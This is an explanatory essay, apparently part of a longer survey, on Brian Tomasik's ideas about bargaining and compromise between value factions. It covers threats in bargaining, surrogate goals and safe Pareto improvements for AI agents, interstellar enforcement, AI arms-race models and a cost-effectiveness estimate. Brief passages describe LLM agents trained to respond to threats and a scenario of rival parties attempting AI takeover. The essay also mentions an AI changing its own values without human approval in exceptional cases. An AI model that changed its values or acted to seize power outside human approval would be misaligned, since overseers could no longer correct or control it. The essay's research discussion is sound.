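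Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) contains a general version of this argument. The expected surplus from a deal shrinks as the parties learn who is going to win, much as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. In the main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the future. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they control. Each therefore values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000 × 1. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, and both would accept it as long as each had between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

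Power sets the smallest share that each side will accept. If a side is very afraid of losing everything, that share can be far below its chance of winning, so a country with a 90% chance of winning might agree to take half. The claim that the division "must follow power" is therefore too strong, and something other than power has to determine how the rest is divided.

A small movement still has a reason not to hurry. Forethought notes that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A movement that doesn't yet understand what its claim on the future is worth could make the same mistake.

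### Leverage, and rules that ignore power

A faction can also improve its share by having something to offer, as the staple faction does with its design for staples that hold paperclips. Fighting is worth 33.3 to that faction and 66.7 to the paperclip faction. Tomasik gave no numbers for the resulting bargain, so this example assumes that resources spent on the new staples also yield half as many paperclips as they would if spent on paperclips alone.

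If the staple faction gets a share *s* of all resources, it scores 100*s*, and the paperclip faction scores 100(1 − *s*) + 50*s*, or 100 − 50*s*. The product of their gains is largest when *s* is ½, so the factions divide the resources equally even though one is twice as strong. The paperclip faction then scores 75 and the staple faction 50. The staple faction has this leverage because it wouldn't bother to add paperclips if it won outright. This is encouraging for a small movement, since finding something useful to offer may be easier than becoming powerful.

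Power need not matter if somebody outside the dispute can set the rules. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose rules of this kind for two parties. Each party's score for a policy is the fraction of all possible policies that the party likes no better than that one. The compromise is the policy that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible.

To reach the compromise, the first party proposes a set of policies. The second either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first must choose. If the first party offers only a few policies, the second can reply with an equally narrow set of its own favourites, so the first does best to be generous. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly general conditions, two rational parties reach the compromise without the arbitrator needing to know what they want.

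If the possible policies run from keeping no wild habitat to keeping all of it, and the two sides want opposite extremes, the procedure would lead them to keep half, whatever their chances in a fight. But it needs an arbitrator who can make both sides take part, because an ecologist faction that has an 80% chance of winning and isn't risk-averse would rather fight than accept half.

### What a threat does to the bargain

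On Tomasik's scale, defeat is worth 0, so the worst outcome for a faction is that the winner ignores its wishes. But a rival could deliberately act against those wishes, which would be worse than ignoring them. The following figures are an illustration and don't come from his essay.

With even odds, as before, each side expects 50 from fighting, and Nash's solution is about (60.8, 63.1), with the welfarists' score first. The ecologists then announce that if they win, they will create vast numbers of extra suffering animals, an outcome the welfarists score at −40. Fighting is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−40) = 30 to the welfarists. The disagreement point becomes (30, 50), and Nash's solution moves to about (52.0, 72.9). The welfarists lose almost 9 points and the ecologists gain almost 10, although the ecologists have not carried out the threat.

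Making the threat can benefit the ecologists even if carrying it out would use up much of what they had won. If it used up a tenth of their victory, their own disagreement value would fall to 45, and the Nash outcome would be about (54.0, 70.9). Their 70.9 would still be much better than 63.1. The threat must be credible, though. Once the ecologists have won, they gain nothing by creating the animals, so the welfarists would need some reason to think they would do it, such as a machine the ecologists have built to create the animals automatically.

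Suffering reducers are especially exposed to this tactic. Nobody can do much to a paperclip maximiser beyond leaving it without paperclips. The amount of suffering in the world has no comparable limit, and a faction with the resources to create happy minds could probably create miserable ones instead. If the welfarists scored the threatened outcome at −400, the Nash outcome would be about (14.5, 97.9). A strict negative utilitarian is in the worst position, because her best possible world has no suffering and anything else is a loss.

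A bigger danger than a poor share of the light cone is that the two sides may misjudge each other, so that the welfarists refuse to give in and the ecologists then carry out their threat. For people who aim to prevent suffering, that could be worse than never having bargained.

The welfarists could commit to never giving in. If the ecologists believed this, they'd have no reason to make the threat. But would-be threateners lose out under this policy, so they may punish anyone who adopts it, to discourage others from doing so.

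### Surrogate goals

FRI's researchers also had the idea of using surrogate goals to deflect threats, but it came too late for Tomasik's main essays on compromise. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work at the institute in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it and first described it publicly in December 2017, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a post now on the center's site. He thanked Tomasik, among others, for comments on a draft.

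In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. If Alice refuses to pay and Bob carries out this threat, the result is a harmless metal sphere.

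In the illustration above, the welfarists would let an agent negotiate for them, and the agent would dread some harmless object as much as it dreads the extra suffering. The ecologists would then threaten to produce the object. The agent still values a fight at 30, so the deal is still (52.0, 72.9) and the welfarists lose as many points as before. But if the negotiations fail and the ecologists win, the real outcome is worth 0 to the welfarists instead of −40. Baumann was clear that a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, and that Alice may still hand over her money.

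A surrogate goal is hard to choose. Its object has to be rare, or Alice will waste effort preventing it when nobody has threatened her. The goal also has to be separate from what she really wants. If she chose "prevent murder", Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. Baumann preferred a goal that Bob can threaten to any degree, such as one by which a larger sphere is worse, so that he can strengthen his threat without also threatening to kill her.

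Bob must also believe that Alice has changed her goals, but after the change she has a strong reason to hide it. Baumann therefore thought she should announce the change before making it. People can't easily give themselves new goals, so he expected the method to be more practical for AI systems, whose designers could build in a surrogate goal from the start and perhaps let others verify it.

The most delicate requirement is that Alice's change should make threats against her neither more nor less attractive. The change might invite more extortion, because death threats are illegal and threats to make spheres aren't. If it made threats less attractive, Bob might punish her for changing. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), Baumann identified private information as a key obstacle, because neither side knows exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other. In *Surrogate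 goals and private information* (2019), Baumann set out to model one form of this problem, in which only the threatener knows how much reputation or goodwill he would lose by making each threat.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens an AI agent's user, for example with spending $100 on negative advertisements. They paired each threat with an equally expensive one that would not harm the user, such as burning the $100. If the surrogate goal works, the agent gives in to both equally often.

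Simply explaining surrogate goals in a prompt worked badly. Training the model on its own responses to ordinary threats worked much better, and so did a procedure with three prompts. The first prompt is used to detect a threat to burn money, and the second to rewrite it as an ordinary threat. The third, which contains no mention of surrogate goals, is used to choose a response. The three-prompt procedure also had the smallest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

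The models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now outdated. A more important limitation is that the experiments tested only how the victim responds, not whether a real opponent would choose the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that cares equally about both threats gives its opponent no reason to prefer the harmless one.

### Safe Pareto improvements

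In 2022 Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates SPIs with a version of Chicken, the game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve and suffer badly if both dare.

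| | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players might like to agree in advance that both will swerve, but if each expects the other to back down anyway, each hopes for 5 and neither will settle for less. Instead, they agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and bind themselves to a rule that turns what they wrote into real moves and payments.

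The rule uses the second player's option to concede, which she would never choose unprompted and which leaves the payoffs at 8 and 0. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives her 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots between both actually daring and both swerving, with odds that give each an average of −2.

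Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic problem and have no reason to play differently. No outcome is worse for either player, and most are better. They don't have to agree on what is fair or on what would have happened otherwise.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested such methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments between the players made safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) much more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make agreeing on an SPI harder, because the players could use them to redistribute the gains. Another of their schemes raises money by selling an outsider a security that pays out when the players do badly. This scheme could hardly work in a contest for the whole light cone, because there would be no outsider to buy the security.

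The Center on Long-Term Risk published its latest assessment of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in 2026, in the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* by Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher there. He considers SPIs an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. He thinks advanced systems will probably use them without help, but the chance that they won't is high enough that people still need to work on it.

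In one example, two parties are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if they can't reach a deal, each will attempt a takeover without using the device. They would still fight, but neither would be worse off than before, and the world would survive.

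DiGiovanni worries about whether each party would choose to take part. If the arrangement makes failure less terrible, a party may demand more, much as an insured driver may take more risks. Suppose a party demands 60% whether or not its rival joins the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that its rival would stay out. The arrangement has then led the party to demand more without any visible change of policy, and a rival who suspects this may refuse to join. The parties may also want different SPIs, which brings back the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid.

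Macé and colleagues summarise a partial answer from 2024 in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Parties that are transparent enough to each other plausibly have individual reasons to adopt strategies that guarantee each of them at least its least preferred trade. But the proof assumes that the parties commit simultaneously and can verify how the others' strategies would have responded to different commitments. It also assumes that they don't expect rivals who reject such strategies to punish those who adopt them. DiGiovanni wants to relax or better understand all these assumptions.

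The timing of a surrogate goal could matter too. For safety, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for such cases.

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements address the outcome suffering reducers most need to avoid, which is someone carrying out a threat. They don't restore the share of the bargain that a credible threat takes away, and nobody has shown that they work between real opponents when the stakes are high.

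### Keeping a bargain across galaxies

A deal made on Earth might have to hold over enormous distances. Tomasik imagined a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies about 110 million light-years across that includes our own. Representatives would travel as digital signals. The most distant would take 55 million years to arrive, and decisions would take just as long to get back to their homes. If the galaxies stayed within reach of one another for a trillion years, there would be time for about 10,000 rounds of negotiation, or somewhat fewer because space keeps expanding.

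Sending the signals may be the easy part. Tomasik cited an estimate that a 22-terawatt transmission would be detectable 720 light-years away, and supposed that messages would have to pass from star to star. But range increases with the square root of power, so a direct signal across 55 million light-years would need about 130 billion terawatts, or about 0.03% of the sun's output.

Enforcing an agreement across distant galaxies is much harder. The congress could send inspectors, but inhabitants who had broken the agreement could destroy them and report that all was well. Tomasik thought it might work better to have every faction present in every galaxy, in proportion to its power, so that they could keep one another in check locally. Even then, one faction might wipe out the others in some galaxy, and the rest of the supercluster might not find out or be able to respond.

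A round of negotiation would take about 100,000 years within the Milky Way, compared with 110 million across the supercluster. Tomasik argued that compromise within the galaxy would still be important, because it has 100 to 400 billion stars. But the supercluster has about 200 trillion, so for someone who counts suffering in proportion to the number of stars, a deal limited to the Milky Way leaves out more than 99% of what is at stake.

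He concluded that the easiest time to divide the light cone is before anyone sends out self-replicating probes. The factions could each take a different region, or they could agree on one compromise design for every probe. With a common design, nobody could cheat by colonising more than their fair share.

This works only if the probes and their descendants keep the same goals for billions of years, and Tomasik doubted that complex, learning machines could. If values drift apart in galaxies that never communicate, conflict may return. But a faction that won everything and sent out probes with its own values would also eventually lose control of them, so if it cares about the distant future, winning outright is worth less to it than the 100 points in the model. If machines could reliably preserve their goals, nobody would need inspectors to enforce the common design.

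On Earth, the parties could revise an agreement as their values changed. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. But whichever side is stronger at the review can dictate the new terms, so both may race to gain strength before it.

Forethought also suggests that rivals could expand at the same pace, so that neither can ever win with a single betrayal, or jointly build an AI-controlled force that upholds the treaty. The article is uncertain whether either arrangement would hold, but more hopeful than not. Both require the parties to be close enough to watch each other, which is another reason to reach an agreement before the probes leave.

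For a growing movement, that deadline conflicts with Tomasik's advice to hold out for better terms. Waiting is safe only while the movement's rivals still need its agreement, and they may no longer need it once one of them can launch probes alone.

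## Late 2013 and early 2014: proposals for promoting cooperation and an estimate of their worth

Tomasik had called it urgent to find ways to make and keep agreements, and over the next six months he wrote several essays on how people might do so. The broadest is *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, now on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. It draws on political science, sociology and ethics, and he may have added some of its suggestions in later revisions.

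### Blending values

Tomasik's most unusual proposal was to change what people want. If deep ecologists and animal welfarists got to know each other so well that everyone came to care equally about ecosystems and animal suffering, they would have nothing to fight over. He thought they would then choose roughly the policies that two equally strong factions would have agreed on in a bargain. Nobody would have to enforce this arrangement, because everyone would be doing what they wanted.

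He compared moral feelings to commitments that evolution has built into us. Love commits people to look after a partner, and anger commits them to retaliate even when doing so greatly harms them. Sympathy for a former opponent could similarly help sustain a compromise. His historical example was religious tolerance, which Europeans may have come to value partly because their wars of religion had been so destructive.

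Tomasik argued that both sides should welcome blending their values as long as the mixture roughly reflects their power beforehand. But on his own curve of possible deals, a population that gives equal weight to the two scores picks the point where their sum is largest, which is 50 for the welfarists and 75 for the ecologists. The welfarists could already expect 50 from fighting, so they would gain nothing from blending.

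A weak group can do worse still. If the welfarists have a fifth of the power, and their values get a fifth of the weight in the mixture, the population maximises 0.2*A* + 0.8*D*. The ecologists then get 98.4 points and the welfarists get 12.5, when fighting would have been worth 20 to them. To get the 33.3 points of Nash's solution, the welfarists would need 40% of the weight, twice their share of power. The result depends on the shape of the curve, and with a quarter circle the same mixture would give the welfarists about 24 and the ecologists about 97, which is better for both groups than fighting. Still, a small movement can't assume that it will benefit from blending values in proportion to power.

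Tomasik worried that people might predictably drift towards one side. Some religions discourage their members from mixing with outsiders for this reason, and an altruist might hesitate to marry somebody who spends all his money on expensive cars and cruises. But Tomasik thought many people would accept the risk, because each side tends to believe its view is obviously more sensible.

Tomasik also considered whether beliefs about the nature of morality could encourage cooperation. People who believe in moral facts but aren't certain what those facts are should treat disagreement as evidence that they may be wrong. People who don't believe in moral facts may still want to follow the values they would hold after more thought and experience, and other people's views hint at what those values would be. Tomasik thought the idea of moral truth was confused and didn't want to promote it for the sake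 of peace. He compared doing so to telling children about Santa Claus to make them behave, which stops working on clever children. He didn't want to campaign against the idea either, because people might conclude that they were entitled to ignore one another.

The practical methods are familiar, such as liberal education, interfaith dialogue and foreign exchanges. Tomasik cited a meta-analysis of 515 studies in which more contact between groups was associated with less conflict, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3. This correlation is modest and may arise partly because tolerant people seek out more contact. He acknowledged that the political scientist Robert Putnam had found less trust in some diverse communities. He was also interested in a 1990s programme that brought together young scholars and policymakers from India and Pakistan. Both governments opposed it, and it closed because participants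 had trouble getting visas.

### Making defection visible

Tomasik suggested that players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would have less reason to defect if other people could see their choice. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 point more if the other defects. If a defector also loses reputation worth more than 2 points, cooperation is the better choice in both cases. Websites such as Slashdot and Quora already gave users reputation scores, and he hoped similar scores might spread to the rest of life.

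He thought openness mattered even more between governments, because they can keep an arms treaty more easily when each can see what the other is doing. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling on a paradox noticed by the physicist Leo Szilard. A country might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it isn't preparing a surprise attack.

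Tomasik took the danger of tyranny seriously, and he liked the writer David Brin's idea that citizens should watch the authorities who watch them. He also noted that surveillance and stronger government probably lower the risk of a global catastrophe, and so make it more likely that humanity will colonise space. He wrote only that people who prioritise preventing suffering may feel ambivalent about this.

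### Democracy, trade and world government

Democracy gives the losing side a better option than fighting. In Tomasik's model, if each faction's votes reflect its power, every faction can expect more from elections than from a struggle for absolute rule. He also cited research suggesting that elected leaders have more reason than dictators to provide things that benefit everybody, including peace. However, people accept defeat at an election only if they trust the winners to respect the bargain, so democracy needs some of the enforcement that Tomasik hoped it would provide.

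Trade gives countries something to lose by going to war, and Tomasik thought it also made them more sympathetic to each other. He cited the American politician Jon Huntsman's example of alfalfa farmers in Utah, for whom China had gone "from enemy to customer". The historian Margaret MacMillan, however, argued that globalisation can provoke nativism, and may have contributed to the First World War in this way. Tomasik guessed that such reactions are temporary and that the long-term trend is towards tolerance. Even a temporary reaction could be dangerous, though, if it coincided with a race for AGI.

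His most ambitious hope was a world government that could enforce bargains between states, as courts enforce contracts between citizens. More modestly, he repeated the political scientist Robert Keohane's advice that international institutions should set clear rules, monitor compliance and specify penalties. They should also assure countries of continued dealings with each other, since that expectation makes cooperation possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Permanent institutions also make each new negotiation easier, as happened with successive rounds of trade talks.

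In *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, Tomasik argued that strong global governance would benefit even the small "rogue" groups of AI developers that it restrained, because each would otherwise have to race against all the others. He compared them to hockey players who choose not to wear helmets but support a rule requiring everyone to wear them. This argument leaves open how the world government would be held to its own promises, and groups would have reason to fight for control of a government strong enough to enforce every bargain.

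Tomasik wanted more research on the theory of compromise too, though he wondered whether game theory might do harm. Some people cooperate by instinct in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, then learn in a game theory course that defection is rational. He concluded that knowing game theory would probably help on balance, and that rational agents would learn it anyway because those without it lose resources.

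He also looked for technologies that would encourage cooperation without speeding up dangerous ones, and mentioned that a friend had suggested better machine translation. The example proved unlucky, because in 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper about translation.

Tomasik didn't expect any of these projects to be an overlooked way to do a lot of good with few resources, because so many people already work for peace and tolerance. But he thought their wide support made them relatively "safe bets".

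### Wisdom ahead of technology

Tomasik was less favourable to technology in general. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), he took up a term that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had used for AI. Differential intellectual progress means prioritising intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it, so in AI, safety research should outpace capability research. Tomasik extended the idea to society as a whole, and wanted philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation to advance faster than most technology.

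A team in a race has to build whatever will win, even if it is much worse than what the team would have liked, and has no time to consider what anyone else wants. If the race slows down, the parties have time to negotiate, and developers have time to add safeguards, such as measures against simulations that suffer. Tomasik asked readers to imagine people in the Middle Ages developing technology so quickly that they were about to build AGI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but he doubted that this could have replaced the wisdom we gained by waiting centuries.

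He was unsure what this implied for economic growth. Richer countries tend to be more peaceful and democratic, but that could depend on how rich they are rather than how fast they became rich. His argument depends on whether the world gains more wisdom per percentage point of growth when growth is slow or when it is fast. A cold war between the United States and China would complicate the matter further, because it would slow the economy while speeding up research with military uses.

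Slowing down only some of the competitors could also backfire, because the thoughtful ones are less likely to win if they pause while the rest carry on. Tomasik therefore wanted attitudes to change in every country. But he thought the danger was small if only the United States slowed down, because most civilian technology crosses borders and other countries tend to follow America's pace in military technology.

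He guessed that a dollar did more good at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked directly on AI safety, than in general efforts to make society more reflective. The broader idea was mainly useful for judging the side effects of other choices, such as encouraging a cousin to study physics and philosophy instead of electrical engineering. Some of the essay dates from after October 2013. For example, its warning that faster computer hardware would make AI harder to control comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014.

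Tomasik called wisdom "positive-sum", meaning that everybody can gain from it, but he cautioned that more resources for everybody don't always leave everybody better off. He imagined a Stone Age world in which one tribe wants to preserve nature and another wants to develop it. The preservers get their way by default while both tribes remain ignorant, but they may lose if both become wiser, because development becomes possible. But he argued that wisdom would also help the tribes agree on modest development with safeguards, which could be better for both than a war.

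His other counterexample is harder to answer. Many altruists support building shelters where some people could survive a global disaster and rebuild civilisation. Tomasik thought suffering reducers should probably oppose them, because shelters make space colonisation more likely without making the colonists more humane. Suppose 10 people work for shelters and 1 works against them, and progress depends on the difference, 9. If better education raises the numbers to 1,000 and 100, the difference is 900. The ratio is the same, but net support for shelters is 100 times as large. He called this a clear exception and hoped there weren't too many others.

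### The forecast of a government race

In the December 2013 LessWrong version of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Tomasik predicted that governments had a decent chance of building AGI first. He expected the American military, if it wasn't already secretly ahead, to eventually confiscate the work from a company such as Google or Goldman Sachs. In the later text, he replaced Goldman Sachs with Facebook and supported the forecast by citing the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and Sam Altman's view that governments could outspend any private company.

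He allowed for three exceptions. AI might improve so suddenly that no government saw it coming, developers might stay hidden, or they might move to a country that protected them. A commenter added that governments might fail to notice. Another thought that many top engineers would rather earn $150,000 at Google than $200,000 working for the government.

As of late 2026, private companies are still building the most advanced AI. Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to take them over in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, but this hasn't happened. However, the American government runs what Conner (2026) describes in a Lawfare article as licensing in practice. This is closer to the weaker outcome Tomasik allowed for in his revised text, in which governments "at least partner closely with Google".

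Tomasik feared that rival governments would neglect safety to win an AI race. He relied on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a skill drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, so *e* measures the enmity between teams.

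If no team knows even its own skill, a small cut in safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds a risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If *μ* is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

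| | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = ½ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every column, which supports Tomasik's hopes for tolerance and internationalism. The effect of openness fits his hopes less well. The teams are safest when they know nothing about their skills, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Openness helps in one comparison, where two moderately hostile teams that already know their own skills reveal them to each other. Armstrong and colleagues didn't model treaties, so their result doesn't count against inspections that check whether countries are keeping an agreement, but it does mean that transparency in general can't be relied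 on to make a race safer.

### Whether countries could agree to stop

Inspections matter most if countries would prefer that nobody race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is true of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that raced to build it would risk an attack by its rivals, losing control of the AI, and the collapse of its own democracy. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to.

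Suppose those dangers reduce the payoff for racing against a rival who holds back from 5 to 2, while the other payoffs stay the same. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better when *q* is more than ½. A country that knows its rival will hold back therefore does better by holding back too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma this knowledge would only make defection more tempting.

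Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. This is doubtful while the companies that sell AI to the public are also building the most advanced systems. Their argument also assumes that governments understand the dangers. A government that thinks it can control the machine may still value winning at 5.

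Tomasik's revised text includes discouraging evidence from the nuclear age. The arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood wrote in 1986 that no agreement had stopped the United States from making a technological change it wanted and could have achieved while the agreement was in force. Tomasik also pointed to more encouraging examples, the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Because countries can build robotic and nanotechnological weapons more secretly than nuclear ones, he thought they might be better comparisons for AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise argues that nuclear analogies mislead AI policy.

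Verification remains a weak point. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but that neither side explained how this would work.

### Whether to talk about it

A friend warned Tomasik that discussing an arms race might start one by making governments take AI seriously sooner. Tomasik quoted a story from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might try to prevent advanced AI because of its dangers. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

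Before posting the essay, Tomasik asked for advice in two private conversations, and the consensus was that he should go ahead. In the revised text he gave several reasons to think the risk from publicity was small. Films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar, and governments can't design inspections for a technology they don't understand. He also thought that governments with decades of warning would be more likely to negotiate and less likely to panic. If publicity did prove dangerous, people could promote international cooperation without mentioning AI.

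He was probably right that nobody could have contained the idea. Katzke and Futerman report that by 2024 a commission that advises the American Congress was recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Early warning did less for diplomacy than he had hoped. The United States and China did not agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" until September 2026, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

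### An estimate in ten factors

In January 2014 Tomasik estimated the value of this kind of work. He followed a single chain of events in which two superpowers compete to build the first AGI, and chose guesses he considered too low so that the result would be a lower bound. Some of the figures may date from his later revisions. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

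| Factor | Guess | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives risks other than AI for the next few centuries | 40% | 0.4 |
| It develops AGI in that time | 20% | 0.08 |
| The AGI embodies human values | 5% | 0.004 |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Nations would compete to build the first AGI | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A very large effort would turn this into a compromise | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
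| One person-year's share of that effort | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Reduction in suffering from the compromise | 1/1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| The difference between the two nations' values would have lasted | 10% | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Chance that the work helps, minus chance that it harms | 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |

The very large effort is 1% of the world's 5 billion workers, or 50 million people, working on cooperation for 200 years. That comes to 10 billion person-years. Tomasik assumed that each person-year contributes equally, so half the effort would have half the chance of success.

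He derived the reduction of 1 in 1,000 by supposing that one of two rival superpowers cares slightly more about suffering. If it wins, the future contains an amount *X* of suffering, and if its rival wins, 1.02*X*. With even odds, the expected amount is 1.01*X*. He supposed that a compromise would lower this to 1.009*X*, because the first measures against suffering require the fewest resources. On these figures alone, suffering reducers could do just as well by raising the more humane power's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, since 0.55*X* + 0.45 × 1.02*X* is also 1.009*X*.

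The estimate also depends on the amount of suffering at stake. Tomasik used Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ human lives going on for 10¹⁰ years in the Virgo Supercluster, or 10⁴⁸ years of experience. He assumed that only 10⁻⁵ of this would be suffering, and gave a future with so many minds a probability of 10⁻⁸. Finally, he multiplied by 10⁻¹⁰ because it seems incredible that we, of everyone who will ever live, would be among the few who can influence so many others. The result is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁴⁸ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10²⁵ years of suffering.

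Multiplying 6 × 10⁻²¹ by 10²⁵ gives 60,000 years of suffering prevented by each year of work, or 30 years per hour if a year has 2,000 working hours. Tomasik assumed that hiring somebody who would otherwise do nothing of moral importance costs $150,000 a year. Each dollar would then prevent 0.4 years of suffering, or about 150 days.

### The guesses behind the number

The result depends mostly on numbers nobody knows how to estimate. Tomasik pointed out that if the discount for our incredible position is 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, the result is 100,000 times as large. A year of work then prevents 6 billion years of suffering, and a dollar prevents 40,000 years. The guess of 20% for AGI now looks far too low, but replacing it with certainty would only multiply the result by five. Even raising all six probabilities at the top of the table to 100% would make the result only 500,000 times as large.

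For the last factor, Tomasik guessed that attempts to promote cooperation have a 65% chance of succeeding and a 35% chance of doing equal harm, for instance if activists disrupt a stable nuclear deterrent. The difference gives a factor of 0.3. Even chances would make the estimate zero, and with a 45% chance of success and a 55% chance of harm, a year of work would cause 20,000 years of suffering. Lowering the other guesses only brings the estimate closer to zero, but lowering this one can make it negative. Since 65% isn't an especially cautious guess, the estimate is not a true lower bound.

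Speculative physics causes a different problem, because any chance that infinite computation is possible makes the expected suffering at stake infinite, and so also the value of every second spent on compromise. Tomasik replied that this would be equally true of anything else that affects the far future, so it shouldn't change which project is best. He also thought the chance of our influencing infinitely many minds might shrink to zero.

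He was uneasy about letting such tiny probabilities decide anything, so he offered another reason, partly inspired by the philosopher Will MacAskill, to work on the distant future. Suppose short-term work is certain to be worth 1, while long-term work is worth *N* with probability 1/*N* and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected value of 1. If people start with long-term work and learn halfway through that it won't pay off, they can switch and still gain half the value of short-term work. For a large *N*, the expected value of this plan is about 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

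People who instead start with short-term work, and switch if they learn that the long term matters, can expect about 1 from the short-term work and half of 1 from the long-term work, again 1.5 in total. Tomasik acknowledged that the order could be reversed, but he preferred to start with long-term work because it would leave people wiser when they had to decide. He called this argument suggestive, not airtight.

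### Robustness

Tomasik asked readers not to compare his figure with the cost-effectiveness estimates charities use. He expected most of the benefits of compromise to come from chains of events that he hadn't modelled. He wrote that the strongest reason to promote cooperation is probably its robustness. Most future suffering may have causes that nobody can foresee today, and our descendants will be better able to deal with them if they have peaceful institutions and humane values.

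He also had more specific reasons. Laws to protect conscious machines are easier to imagine in a stable society than in a lawless one. People who don't fear violence find it easier to be kind. Other altruists may return the favour if suffering reducers promote something that everybody wants. These benefits don't depend on two superpowers racing to build AGI, and some of them would remain even if nobody ever built one.

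But the robustness argument still requires cooperation to reduce suffering overall, and the estimate leaves out the effect that worried Tomasik when he wrote about surveillance. Peace may increase suffering if it makes humanity more likely to survive and colonise space. He estimates that two centuries of work by 50 million people would reduce expected future suffering by only 6 parts in 100 billion. If the same work made colonisation even one part in 10 billion more likely, it would do more harm than good.

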